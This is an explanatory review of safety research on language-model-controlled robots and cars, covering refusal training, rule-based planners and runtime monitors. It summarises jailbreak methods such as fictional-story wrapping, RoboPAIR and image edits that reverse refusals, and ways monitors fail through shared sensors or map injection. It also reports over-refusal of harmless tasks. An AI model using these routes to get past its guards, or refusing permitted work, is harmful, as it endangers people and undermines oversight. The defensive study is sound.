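In *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied robots that exchange messages. The attacker talks to one robot and tries to make it pass a malicious instruction to the others. One of the three simulated scenarios is a warehouse patrol, in which each robot must stay in its assigned zone. Across all the experiments, forwarded messages triggered 512 of the 832 unsafe events (61.5%).

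Resistance to direct attacks was a poor predictor of how far the behaviour spread. GPT-5.1 had a perfect score on the team's test of malicious prompts, yet in the warehouse it scored 0.62 for spread on a scale from 0 to 1. A model may refuse a request from an outsider but accept the same request from another robot. The study's "obedience" score reached 1.00, but it counts only attacker inputs that the first robot had already accepted. An unsafe event in the warehouse scenario meant crossing a zone boundary, which is a serious failure if only the map protects the zone but does not mean that anyone was injured.

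*Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems* (Khalid and Min, September 2026) assumes that a language model managing the fleet has already accepted a false report of obstacles from somebody posing as a safety authority. It therefore gives no attack success rate, but measures how much a false report disrupts the fleet and how a better response could limit that disruption.

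The simulated warehouse is a grid of 48 by 28 cells, with three pickup points and teams of 3, 6, 9 or 12 robots. A planner assigns routes to one robot at a time. Each route reserves cells for specific times, and the planner must fit later robots' routes around those reservations. If a false obstacle makes one robot detour, it can take cells that another robot needed, forcing that robot to change its route too. Khalid and Min call this a behavioural cascade.

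The tests covered four kinds of false report: isolated obstacles on some routes, longer obstacles on every route, a mixture that included irrelevant obstacles, and obstacles that sealed off delivery points. Each combination of report type and team size had 15 runs. If the fleet treated a report that sealed off delivery points as true, the affected robots could not finish their jobs.

The proposed response divides the robots into three groups. Some inspect the claimed obstacles from a safe distance. Robots that would reach a claimed obstacle before the first group could check it take a temporary detour, and the rest keep to their original routes. A separate language-model module, which never receives the attacker's message, assigns the roles. As soon as a robot sees that a cell is clear, the planner can shorten the detours.

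The comparison uses a containment score based on extra distance travelled. A score of 1 means the false report caused no extra travel, 0 means it caused as much as believing the report outright, and a negative score means it caused even more. "Minimum inspection" sends only as many robots as needed to view the claimed cells while the others wait. "Full inspection" sends every robot.

| False report | Robots | Minimum inspection | Full inspection | Khalid and Min's method |
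|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated obstacles | 3 | −3.89 | −5.14 | 1.00 |
| Isolated obstacles | 12 | −1.16 | −6.56 | 0.96 |
| Obstacles on every route | 3 | −5.49 | −8.90 | −0.65 |
| Obstacles on every route | 12 | −0.05 | −0.47 | 0.83 |
| Mixed | 3 | −16.60 | −22.10 | 0.60 |
| Mixed | 12 | −3.87 | −5.42 | 0.95 |

Checking everything first caused more extra travel than accepting the false information. This pattern held for every team size, although the largest negative scores are inflated by the small detour in the comparison case. The new method failed in one case, when three robots had obstacles on every route, because the team was too small to spare a robot for inspection.

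For a warehouse operator, the result supports sending one or two robots to check a suspicious report while the others continue to work. However, it applies only to false reports that add an obstacle, because Khalid and Min tested no other kind. The worst outcome in their study was therefore lost time. They did not test the more dangerous false report that a closed aisle has reopened.

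## Getting the model itself to refuse unsafe instructions

Safety scanners and emergency brakes cannot detect that a robot is taking goods to the wrong place or that a passenger has asked for an illegal turn, so developers also try to make the planning model itself refuse unsafe instructions.

The model should carry out safe instructions and override unsafe ones. Testing only one of these can mislead, because a car can look safe by ignoring every passenger or capable by obeying every one. *Language2Drive* addresses this by scaling a car's driving score by how well it follows language, so a car that drives perfectly but fails to follow any instructions earns at most 1 point out of 100. *Vision and Language* points out that over-cautious driving can also be unsafe. A car that stops in moving traffic over a harmless request is one example.

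### How SafeDriveVLA decides whether to obey

In October 2026 Xie and colleagues presented SafeDriveVLA, a driving model trained for both sides of this aim. They started from a weakness in recorded driving data. Drivers constantly decide whether it is safe yet to follow the navigation instruction, as well as how to steer and brake, but the recording contains only the resulting path. In two similar scenes with the instruction "change lanes left", one car may move over while the other stays in its lane, and the network has to infer why.

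Xie and colleagues therefore labelled every recorded frame with one of three modes. In strict mode the driver carries out the instruction at once, in cautious mode the driver follows it while giving way to hazards, and in fallback mode the driver overrides it. Software assigned the labels from the car's motion over the next 2.5 seconds. For example, a left turn counted as strict if the car covered at least 70% of the distance it could have covered in that time, as fallback if less than 10%, and as cautious in between. The trained model has to output a mode before any movement.

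To choose well, the driving model needs a prediction of what would happen if it obeyed, which a second network, called a world model, provides. Software matches words in the instruction to one of six manoeuvres and looks up a typical movement for that manoeuvre, usually an average of recorded ones. The world model then predicts how the scene would change over the next 2.5 seconds if the car made that movement regardless of what was in the way. The driving model uses this prediction, the camera image and the instruction to output the mode and then the path.

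Suppose a passenger says "turn left" as a pedestrian steps into the side road. The world model predicts a scene of the car turning towards the pedestrian, and the driving model should then choose fallback and wait. As in a modular car, an engineer can see which mode was chosen, but not why, because the network learned the decision from examples instead of applying a written rule.

### Obedience and safety in the driving tests

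Xie and colleagues measured obedience on 210 simulated routes with no traffic, where the car should follow every instruction. They measured safety on 150 conflict routes, where an instruction that would be harmless elsewhere arrives just as a hazard appears. SimLingo, the research VLA that completed no lane changes in closed loop, accepts a prompt tag that sets whether it prioritises instructions or safety. The last three rows of the table show the results for SafeDriveVLA as its designers added components.

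| Model | Safe instructions followed | Collisions on conflict routes | Traffic violations | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo, default | 52.4% | 66 | 60 | 72.8 |
| SimLingo, told to prioritise instructions | 55.6% | 166 | 57 | 56.3 |
| SimLingo, told to be safe | 55.6% | 60 | 61 | 72.8 |
| SafeDriveVLA without modes or world model | 55.1% | 46 | 47 | 79.2 |
| SafeDriveVLA with modes only | 59.8% | 40 | 10 | 87.3 |
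| SafeDriveVLA, complete | 83.0% | 38 | 9 | 85.9 |

Telling SimLingo to prioritise instructions made it follow them three percentage points more often but caused 100 additional collisions. Telling it to be safe prevented only six of the default model's 66 collisions. A sentence or tag in the prompt can easily make a driving model more dangerous, but it is evidently a poor way to make one safer.

SafeDriveVLA had 38 collisions, compared with 60 for the safest version of SimLingo. Most of the improvement came from the basic network, which had 46 collisions without modes or a world model. The modes mainly cut traffic violations, from 47 to 10. The world model mainly improved instruction-following, raising successful lane changes from 15% to 64% on the left and from 24% to 72% on the right. Xie and colleagues think the model with modes alone was too cautious because it could not predict when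 following an instruction would be safe. Training the basic network on five times as much data made it safer but cut the share of safe instructions it followed from 65.3% to 55.1%.

Thirty-eight collisions on 150 routes is still about one for every four routes. Many were probably ordinary driving errors, because the complete model succeeded almost as often on the conflict routes (67.3%) as on the standard benchmark (68.6%), which has no unsafe instructions. The comparison is loose, since the standard benchmark has 220 routes and guides the car by waypoints. Driving the same 150 routes with harmless instructions would show how many collisions the unsafe ones caused.

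The researchers made that comparison on 15 further routes, where the instructions would be dangerous in any scene. SimLingo's driving score fell from 95.7 to 76.0 and SafeDriveVLA's from 94.7 to 83.9. The basic network's score fell furthest, from 93.0 to 69.7, so the modes and world model helped here. But a few runs could shift an average over 15 routes, and the driving score doesn't measure how often a model refuses. On one conflict route, for example, SafeDriveVLA lost points for leaving its route because it went straight instead of turning left into another vehicle.

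Xie and colleagues tested four other driving models on 300 real recorded scenes, replacing the correct navigation command with a turn that would make the car hit something or leave the road. The models' scores fell by 6 to 18 points out of 100. SafeDriveVLA was not in this test, so all the evidence for it comes from simulation.

The instructions came from fixed lists of phrases, and the software identifies the requested manoeuvre by matching words. An unusual phrase or a misspelling could cause it to fail, though a text normaliser like the one tested on Alpamayo might help with spelling. More seriously, the typical movements contain no information about the requested speed. When a passenger tells the car to speed up, the world model predicts the result of driving along the road at an average pace, so it gives little warning about an order to accelerate at a crossing. The complete model also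 missed requested speeds by an average of 4.3 m/s, or about 15 km/h, compared with at most 1.7 m/s for SimLingo.

The mode matched its label in 90.2% of 600 held-out frames, but in only 77% of those with left turns. The labels are also rough, because the software detects only that the car has stopped. A car waiting at a red light and a car overriding a dangerous order can therefore both count as fallback. Xie and colleagues write that the world model's predictions can be wrong and provide no formal guarantee of safety.

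### Written safety rules and robot planners

A vision-language-action (VLA) model that outputs only movements cannot decline in words. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, gave two such models ordinary kitchen tasks in simulation, with harmful or harmless reasons attached. One model, π0.5, finished the task in 95% to 97% of runs, whatever the reason. The other, OpenVLA-OFT, finished none of the 560 runs that included a reason, even a harmless one. It completed 19 of 20 tasks when no reason was given, so the added sentence itself had caused the failures. A test that used only harmful requests would have made the model look perfectly safe.

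Training a language model to control a robot may also weaken whatever it had learned about harm. Karne and Balaji found that a simple classifier could use the original models' internal activity to separate harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly. After robot training, the chance that the classifier ranked a harmful instruction as more harmful than a harmless one fell by 20 to 27 percentage points when the harm was only implied. Some of the classifier's success on the original models may have come from vocabulary, since a classifier that only counted words did nearly as well.

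Planners built on VLMs can refuse, because they answer in text. *SafeMind* (2025) tested them with pairs of safe and unsafe instructions for the same scene. GPT-4o completed 92.6% of the safe instructions but handled only 10.3% of the unsafe ones safely. When made to reason before each action, it handled 29.8% of the unsafe instructions safely but completed only 77.1% of the safe ones, because it refused more harmless requests. A version that looked up written safety rules and checked its plans in stages reached 58.1% on unsafe instructions and 87.4% on safe ones. The researchers derived those rules from 300 of the benchmark's tasks, so the rules probably fit the remaining tasks unusually well.

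A model that refuses a harmful request in words may also still produce the output that moves the robot. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) compared harmful requests posed as questions with the same requests asking the model to point at a target in an image. The five models tested refused the pointing requests less often, by 31 to 59 percentage points, and safety instructions in the prompt did not eliminate the difference. Training on examples of refused pointing requests helped much more and caused only limited refusal of harmless ones.

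Other models have trouble applying even concrete written limits. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave models a robot's limits, such as a maximum weight, and asked them to point at suitable objects. The leading models of September 2025 broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

Many developers nevertheless put general safety rules in the planner's prompt. *Refusals That Bend* (Lin, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2026) tested how firmly such a planner refuses. The team gave Gemini Robotics-ER 2, a Google model for robot planning, 63 rules and 1,121 tasks that the dataset's creators had labelled unsafe. The model refused 846. The team then used image-editing software to add an everyday object to the picture of the scene and resubmitted the same instruction, trying 20 different objects, one at a time, for each task.

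In 20.2% of the tasks, adding at least one of the objects to the picture reversed the refusal. In one case, the planner refused to put travel bags beside a fire exit and named the risk, but when the picture also contained a stack of books, or an orange, it planned to carry every bag there. Random variation in the model's answers explains little of the effect, because resubmitting the unchanged picture reversed 0.24% of refusals, compared with an average of 5.68% for pictures with an added object.

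The choice of object made little difference. On a subset of tasks weighted towards the less stable refusals, objects chosen to encourage compliance reversed 20.7% of refusals, and objects drawn at random from a fixed list of 26 reversed 19.0%. A refusal could therefore fail without an attacker, because warehouses usually have objects lying around.

Models most often failed to refuse when the hazard was apparent only from the instruction and the picture together. Lin and colleagues give the example of putting steel wrenches into a bin in a room with a running MRI scanner. How closely the 63 rules matched a task made no measurable difference, which suggests that a longer list would not solve the problem. The study is limited because it used edited pictures, relied on another language model to judge the plans, and did not have a robot carry them out.

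### Keeping the legitimate part of a request

A worker might ask a robot to take a pallet to packing and go through a closed aisle on the way. Refusing the whole request is safe but leaves a legitimate job undone. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RuleGraph, that drops the harmful part of a request and completes the rest.

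Before it reads the instruction, RuleGraph turns six general principles, such as keeping exits clear, into specific rules about the objects present. It then splits the instruction into steps and checks each one in the context of the whole, because steps that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. The acceptable steps become the robot's goal. For each relevant rule, a language model writes a plan that reaches the goal without breaking that rule, and the system merges the plans until one satisfies every rule. A separate model call checks each plan without seeing the planner's justification, which could otherwise bias the result.

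The team compared RuleGraph with two earlier defences, RoboGuard and SafePlan, that accept or reject an instruction as a whole. All three used GPT-4o. "Harmful" in the table is the share of final plans that contained the attack, and "correct" is the share in which the planner refused everything harmful and completed everything legitimate.

| Method | 70 attacks: harmful | 70 attacks: correct | 97 mostly mixed requests: harmful | 97 mostly mixed requests: correct |
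|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.6% | 1.4% | 100% | 0% |
| RoboGuard | 5.7% | 82.9% | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| SafePlan | 2.9% | 94.3% | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| RuleGraph | 0% | 98.6% | 0% | 83.5% |

RuleGraph also completed all 40 harmless instructions in a test set, so its safety did not come from refusing everything. The other two had low "correct" scores on mixed requests, as expected, since neither can split a request. When the team gave one planner all the rules at once instead of one rule at a time, harmful plans rose to 2.1% and correct results fell to 67.0%.

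RuleGraph received an accurate written list of objects and their states, which a robot would have to produce from its camera images. It can also take up to seven rounds of planning and judging for each rule. That delay might be acceptable for a warehouse robot before it starts a job, but not for a car approaching a junction.

For some requests, a model should ask a person for help instead of deciding on its own. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) tests whether models choose correctly between continuing, changing their behaviour and asking for help, and found safety deficiencies across sixteen models. Training on safety examples improved the decisions of two small ones.

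### Refusing a task already under way

Most refusal tests begin before the machine has moved. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a simulated robot arm start a prohibited task and then handed control to a model trained not to do it. Some of these models reliably left a stove off when they controlled the arm from the beginning, but switched it on in every run when they took over halfway. Others left the task unfinished but dropped the bottle the arm was holding.

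To fix this, the team trained the model on frames from throughout the prohibited task, each paired with a command to keep the arm still and the gripper unchanged. After takeover, the model finished the prohibited task in 1.3% of runs and caused no recorded drops or falls. A model trained instead to return the arm to its starting position finished the task in 11.6% of runs and had physical incidents in 4.1%. The team's model still succeeded in 96.9% and 93.1% of runs on two groups of permitted tasks.

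This works only for tasks that the developer has prohibited in advance, and only where holding still is safe. The researchers checked whether holding still was safe before training. It would not be safe for a car halfway across a junction, so the car's refusal has to include a way to clear the junction.

### Can refusal count as a safety function?

Some harms, such as bags left beside a fire exit, are hard to prevent without a component that understands the instruction. If people depend on the model to refuse such instructions, then arguably refusal is already a safety function and developers should specify and test it as one. SafeDriveVLA's modes would help, because the car outputs an explicit decision before it moves, which an engineer can compare with the correct one.

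*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) rejects this approach. It argues that refusal suits chatbots, whose harm lies in the text they produce, but that the harm of an action depends on whether the person who ordered it had the authority to do so, which a model cannot tell from its inputs. This argument is convincing when a supervisor asks for access to a closed aisle, but less so when the danger is to a pedestrian on a crossing, whom the model can detect through its cameras. The stronger objections to relying on the model to refuse are practical.

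Engineers state a scanner's failure rate per hour of operation, whereas refusal tests count failures per unsafe instruction. RuleGraph had no failures in 70 attacks, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 4.2%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a robot that received one unsafe instruction every thousand hours could have up to 42 failures in a million hours, compared with the usual limit of one for a protective stop. More testing would reduce the uncertainty, but only for instructions like those in the test. When Lin and colleagues tested an older Gemini planner, its failure rate varied with the tasks. An added object reversed 28.9% of its refusals on the original tasks and 64.9% on a set designed around less obvious hazards.

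Refusals can improve with a model update. The older planner refused 64.9% of the original tasks and the newer one 78.3%, and the newer one's refusals gave way less often. However, Lin and colleagues tested each planner only on the tasks it had refused, so it is unclear whether the newer one still refuses everything the older one did. Karne and Balaji's results suggest that further training can also weaken refusal. A developer who relied on refusal would have to repeat the whole test after every update.

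Results vary greatly when an attacker keeps trying. Dolphins complied every time Robey and colleagues repeated a request without the incriminating details. Taheri and colleagues let an automated attacker see each defence's internal decisions and revise its request after every failure. The rate of harmful plans rose from 5.7% to 10.0% with RoboGuard and from 2.9% to 8.6% with SafePlan, but stayed at zero with RuleGraph. The RuleGraph result is the best evidence for refusal, although it covers only one method of attack, tested on 70 requests.

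Lin and colleagues' figures suggest that repeated attempts can reverse some refusals but not others. If all the refusals had been equally fragile, trying twenty objects per task would have reversed about 69% of them instead of 20%. A small open model could pick out the fragile ones about 2.4 times as often as chance, without querying the Gemini planner. Its predictions can help both developers and attackers choose which refusals to test.

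Refusal therefore does not yet qualify as a safety function, but it is worth having because it leaves fewer dangerous orders for other safeguards to stop. Google's own account of its robot models, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), treats the model's judgement as one layer, with separate low-level systems for tasks such as avoiding collisions. Google introduced a safety benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, notes that passing such a benchmark does not certify a whole system or settle what a robot may do at a particular site.

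The car assistant in *VehicleArena* (2026), a simulated city for driving agents, shows how a model's refusals and separate safety software can work together. Its written rules require the model to refuse when a passenger asks to open a door while the car is moving, and to suggest stopping first. Separate software keeps the door shut at any speed above zero, whatever the model outputs. If the model wrongly agrees, its answer misleads the passenger, but the door does not open.

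## Checking the plan outside the language model

Engineers can protect a whole driving or delivery plan the way *VehicleArena* protects the car door. The planner proposes an action, and a simpler component that takes no instructions from passengers or signs decides whether the machine carries it out.

### How a monitor takes over

Control engineers call this runtime assurance, and the air force has used it to protect human pilots. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and the F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how an automatic system detected the coming collision with the ground, rolled the jet level and pulled it up. The system compared the jet's predicted path with the terrain, so it needed no information about why the jet was diving.

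The best-known design for checking a controller from outside is the Simplex architecture. A main controller normally runs the system and may be too complex to verify. A runtime monitor watches for danger and, when necessary, hands control to a less capable fallback controller. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), engineers certify the monitor and the fallback in advance and leave the main controller uncertified. In a car, the language-model planner would be the main controller.

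The rule for switching to the fallback is the difficult part. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that break no rule now from a smaller group, the safe set, from which the fallback can still prevent a violation. The monitor has to act before the machine leaves the safe set. If a car can decelerate at *a* and is a distance *d* from a stationary obstacle, its highest safe speed is √(2*ad*), ignoring reaction time. At 20 metres and 4 m/s², that is 12.6 m/s, or about 45 km/h. The planner may choose any speed below this limit, which falls as the car approaches the obstacle.

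The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the planner. If it returns control as soon as the danger has passed, a planner still following a bad instruction will head for the same danger again. A latched monitor keeps the fallback in control until another condition is met, such as a check by a person. Latching is better suited to adversarial instructions than the MiR250's automatic restart after two seconds.

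Monitors that intervene too often create new problems. The F-16 system's designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and one pilot thought a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off.

In road cars, the most familiar monitor of this kind is automatic emergency braking. It estimates the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) and brakes when that time becomes too short. An order to drive on at a crossing doesn't affect it, provided that it has its own sensors and its own access to the brakes. But it acts only when a collision is close, and it doesn't respond to red lights.

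A crude monitor can even make driving worse. In *Causal Scene Narration*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a time-to-collision monitor to a retrained version of LMDrive in the CARLA simulator. The driving score fell from 32.5 to 22.0, and the infraction score also worsened, from 0.754 to 0.658. Developers therefore have to test the monitor and planner together, even after verifying the monitor alone.

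### Turning rules into formulas

Software can enforce an instruction like "drive considerately" only if it is rewritten as a rule about things the software can measure, with the timing spelled out. Temporal logic provides a notation for such rules.

| Rule | Formula | Read aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at a red light | G(red ∧ behindLine → X behindLine) | Always, if the light is red and the car is behind the stop line, then at the next moment the car is still behind the stop line |
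| Keep out of a closed aisle | G(closed(aisle7) → ¬goto(aisle7)) | Always, if aisle 7 is closed, then the robot does not go to aisle 7 |
| Do not block an exit | G(goto(exit2) → F ¬goto(exit2)) | Always, if the robot goes to exit 2, then eventually it does something other than go to exit 2 |

G ("globally") is read as "always", F ("finally") as "eventually", and X as "next". The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and the arrow means "if … then". Some researchers write □ instead of G and ◇ instead of F.

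Small choices in a formula change what it permits. The red-light rule applies only to a car behind the line, so a car already in the junction when the light changes may drive out. The exit rule is flawed because "eventually" sets no deadline, so a robot could block the exit for a week without breaking the rule. A variant called signal temporal logic adds time limits. Li and colleagues use it to detect a stuck car, with a rule that the car must exceed 0.1 m/s within 1.5 seconds whenever it applies more than a little throttle.

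To check a plan, software converts the formula into a small state machine. The closed-aisle rule needs only two states, "kept" and "broken". The software feeds in the plan one step at a time. A step into the closed aisle moves the machine to "broken", and no later step moves it back. The plan passes if the machine is still in "kept" at the end.

Li and colleagues also wrote a rule that if the route command before a junction is "left", the planned path must end more than 20 degrees to the left. Neither this rule nor the one for stuck cars triggered a takeover on 16 simulated routes, but the software around the monitor limited steering and throttle at all times. Richer descriptions of the scene had improved the driving. When the researchers combined them with this software, the score fell from 40.5 to 35.7 because the limits cut evasive manoeuvres short.

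The turning rule also depends on the source of the route command. If the navigation system supplies it, the monitor could stop a planner that a roadside sign had diverted. But if a passenger's false instruction can change the command, the monitor will enforce the wrong turn.

### The safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is the best-known attempt to turn careful driving into formulas. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) bases it on five common-sense rules, including not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that each formal rule pairs a condition, such as a minimum gap, with a proper response the car must make when the condition fails.

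The minimum gap covers a bad case in which the car in front suddenly brakes hard while the car behind is still speeding up. Let v be the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front car. The rear car has a response time ρ, during which it may accelerate at up to a, and it then brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes at no more than B. The minimum gap is

d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

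or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and the response time is 0.5 seconds. The rear car accelerates at a = 2 m/s² during the response time and then brakes at b = 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at B = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 7.75 metres before braking and 32 metres while braking, and the front car covers 14.1 metres. The minimum gap is therefore about 25.7 metres.

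If a passenger then says "get right up behind that van, ten metres", the monitor lets the car close the gap to 25.7 metres and then overrides the planner. Under the same assumptions, if the van braked suddenly with the car ten metres behind, the car would hit it about 1.7 seconds later at a relative speed of nearly 10 m/s.

Emergency braking would not activate at the ten-metre gap while both vehicles hold the same speed, because the closing speed is zero and no collision is predicted. It would react only once the van slowed down. RSS requires the car to keep enough distance beforehand to brake safely if that happens.

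Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car ahead, as long as the assumptions hold. The car starts at a safe gap. Whenever the gap becomes too small, the proper response keeps the cars apart until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. The same reasoning applies the next time the gap becomes too small. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other.

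The minimum gap depends heavily on the braking assumptions. If the rear car could always brake at 8 m/s², the minimum gap would be 9.7 metres and the monitor would allow the passenger's request. If the formula treated the van as able to stop instantly, the gap would be 39.8 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set reasonable values, because very cautious ones would stop traffic from flowing normally. They also note that a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't guarantee that nobody will hit it, so RSS aims only to ensure that the car does not cause an accident.

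### RoboGuard

A distance formula can't cover orders such as "block the fire exit", because the danger depends on what the objects are. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which uses a second language model to turn general rules into formulas for the scene in front of the robot.

Before the robot starts, the designer writes a few rules and describes the robot's functions. The main tests used three rules: respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas. As the robot moves, its mapping software maintains a graph of the places it can reach and the objects near them. The second model receives the rules and the graph, but never the user's request. It reasons through each rule and writes constraints, for example that the robot must never go to the region beside a construction area. Software then joins all the constraints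 with "and".

Ordinary code then converts the planner's proposal into a sequence of steps and checks it against the constraints, as described for the closed aisle. A plan that passes goes ahead unchanged. Ravichandran and colleagues describe the result as following the user's wishes as far as safety allows, but if any step fails, their published algorithm discards the whole proposal and returns the safety constraints in its place. RuleGraph instead removes the bad step and keeps the rest.

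The team tested a planner built on GPT-4o with seven kinds of harmful behaviour, each worded in ten ways, in three types of simulated surroundings. The table shows how often an unsafe plan got through.

| Attack | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a fixed fictional story | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared against the unguarded planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
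| RoboPAIR, with RoboGuard's decisions visible to the attacker | – | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, with the map and the constraints visible too | – | 5.2% |

On a real Jackal robot, RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 attempts without RoboGuard and in none of 35 with it. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a true attack success rate as high as about 8% with RoboGuard. In one of these trials, the attacker told the robot to find a person and run into them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard allowed the search. Once the robot's cameras detected a person, RoboGuard added a constraint that kept the robot away.

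RoboGuard blocked none of the safe tasks, but most of these involved looking at or counting harmless objects, such as chairs. The result is weak evidence that it would also allow safe tasks that require a warehouse robot to work near people and machinery.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard's checking code always enforces the constraints it receives, but not that the second model writes the right constraints. Every failure therefore came from that model's mistakes, such as overlooking that a hammer can be a weapon. When the team stopped the model from reasoning step by step, unsafe plans in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. Taheri and colleagues measured higher rates of unsafe plans for RoboGuard, which suggests that the model's reliability varies with the rules and scenes.

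A constraint may also cover less than it appears to. A formula that forbids going to a region only rules it out as a destination. The robot's navigation function finds its own route, so the robot could still pass through the region on the way to somewhere else unless the route planner has the same restriction.

### Rules taken from traffic law

Road rules are already written down, so a car's developer has less to invent. *SafeAuto* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) converts rules from the California driver's handbook into logic and gives each one a weight. An object detector looks for traffic lights and signs in the camera images. GPT-4o reduces the driving model's description of its next action to a term such as "accelerate". A probabilistic model called a Markov logic network then finds the most likely correct action.

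SafeAuto scores each possible action as e raised to the total weight of the rules it satisfies. Suppose the light is red and the driving model proposes to accelerate. With illustrative weights of 3 for the red-light rule and 1 for a rule to follow the model's proposal, accelerating scores e¹ and stopping scores e³. Stopping is therefore about seven times as likely, so SafeAuto selects it. SafeAuto then adds a sentence such as "the ego vehicle should stop" to the question and asks the same driving model again.

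On one set of recorded drives, SafeAuto's check cut the share of proposed actions that broke a traffic rule from 5.90% to 4.50%. On another, it cut the share from 1.03% to 0.75%, a difference of about two cases in 685. Other parts of SafeAuto, mainly better training and examples from similar past drives, had already lowered the share on the first set from 11.64% to 5.90%.

The check has two weaknesses as protection against attack. Other rules can outweigh a weighted rule, and the driving model still makes the final decision. Correcting the model's text also barely changed the accuracy of its predicted speed and steering, partly because the check corrected few cases. But the link between stated reasoning and action is weak, so a monitor should test the path itself.

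Writing the rules by hand takes a lot of work, and laws change. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) proposes using language models to help write the specifications that monitors enforce, including on systems driven by language models. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, April 2026) does much of this for Chinese traffic law. They split five legal documents into 310 provisions and labelled each with the conditions under which it applies, such as a work zone or a solid white line. Software retrieves a provision only if all its conditions are present in the scene, and a language model then extracts what the driver must and must not do.

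The team scored the results by how closely their wording matched human-written requirements, with 1 as a perfect match. The method scored 0.73 for obligations and 0.77 for prohibitions, compared with 0.36 and 0.39 for the best alternatives. With these scores, a lawyer or engineer would still have to check each requirement before a car enforced it.

Jian and colleagues also installed a monitor in 20 automated vehicles at a national competition, where the cars drove on real roads among simulated traffic. The monitor recorded violations but did not intervene. Although nobody was attacking the cars, 85% crossed lane markings illegally, and more than half failed to give way properly to emergency vehicles, pedestrians or oncoming traffic. A monitor that strictly enforced the law would therefore have overridden most of them, probably often enough to make them impractical to use.

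### Does the planner still need to be trusted?

An outside monitor can make the machine follow a rule whatever the planner proposes, provided that four conditions hold: someone can formalise the rule, the monitor has accurate information about the state of the world, it has the authority and time to act, and a safe fallback exists. Nobody then has to trust the planner to follow that rule.

The reasoning is valid and is the best argument for putting the check outside the model, but an attacker will look for cases where a premise fails. If an attacker can make the planner propose a dangerous plan once an hour, a monitor that misses one in a thousand such plans will fail about once every thousand hours. Hobbs and colleagues recommend runtime assurance to supplement some confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

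The strongest objection to the first premise is that traffic rules have lawful exceptions. A driver may have to cross a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, or go through a red light when a police officer waves them on. A strict formula forbids both. An engineer can add "unless an officer is waving" to the red-light rule, but an attacker in a high-visibility jacket could then wave the car through. Jian and colleagues accept that some temporary departures may be justified, but leave the mechanism for allowing them to future work.

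The best way to handle exceptions is to keep the rules in separate layers, so that an exception to the red-light rule doesn't also suspend the rule against hitting people. If the car wrongly obeys someone waving it through a red light, it enters the junction illegally, but the distance rules still apply and it should still stop for a cyclist.

Even a simple rule can lose its meaning when translated into a formula. One of SafeAuto's most heavily weighted formulas requires that at a solid red light the car does not accelerate, pass on the left or yield. A car that drives through the light at a steady speed satisfies it. But an engineer can find such a mistake by reading the formula and can correct it for every car at once, which nobody can do with the weights of a neural network.

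Formulas can cover mission requirements as well as collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) checks whether a high-level command would still let the vehicle complete its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget. Such a check could catch an instruction that sends goods to the wrong store, if the checkpoints come from the order system. It is less useful in a private car, where the passenger is entitled to change the destination.

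### What the monitor can see

A monitor that uses the planner's camera can make the same mistakes as the planner. If each misses one pedestrian in a thousand, but they have separate sensors and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. If they share the camera and its software, both will miss the same pedestrian one time in a thousand. A patch with no text on it that hides a pedestrian from the planner could then also hide the pedestrian from the monitor.

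SafeAuto has this problem because its object detector uses the same images as the driving model. RoboGuard also has this problem, and Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly corrupted map would make it fail.

Text on a sign could perhaps also reach RoboGuard's second language model. That model never receives the user's request, but it does read the map, and one of the robot's functions queries a vision-language model about an object and adds the answer to the map. The published tests did not cover this route, because the strongest attackers could see the map but could not write to it.

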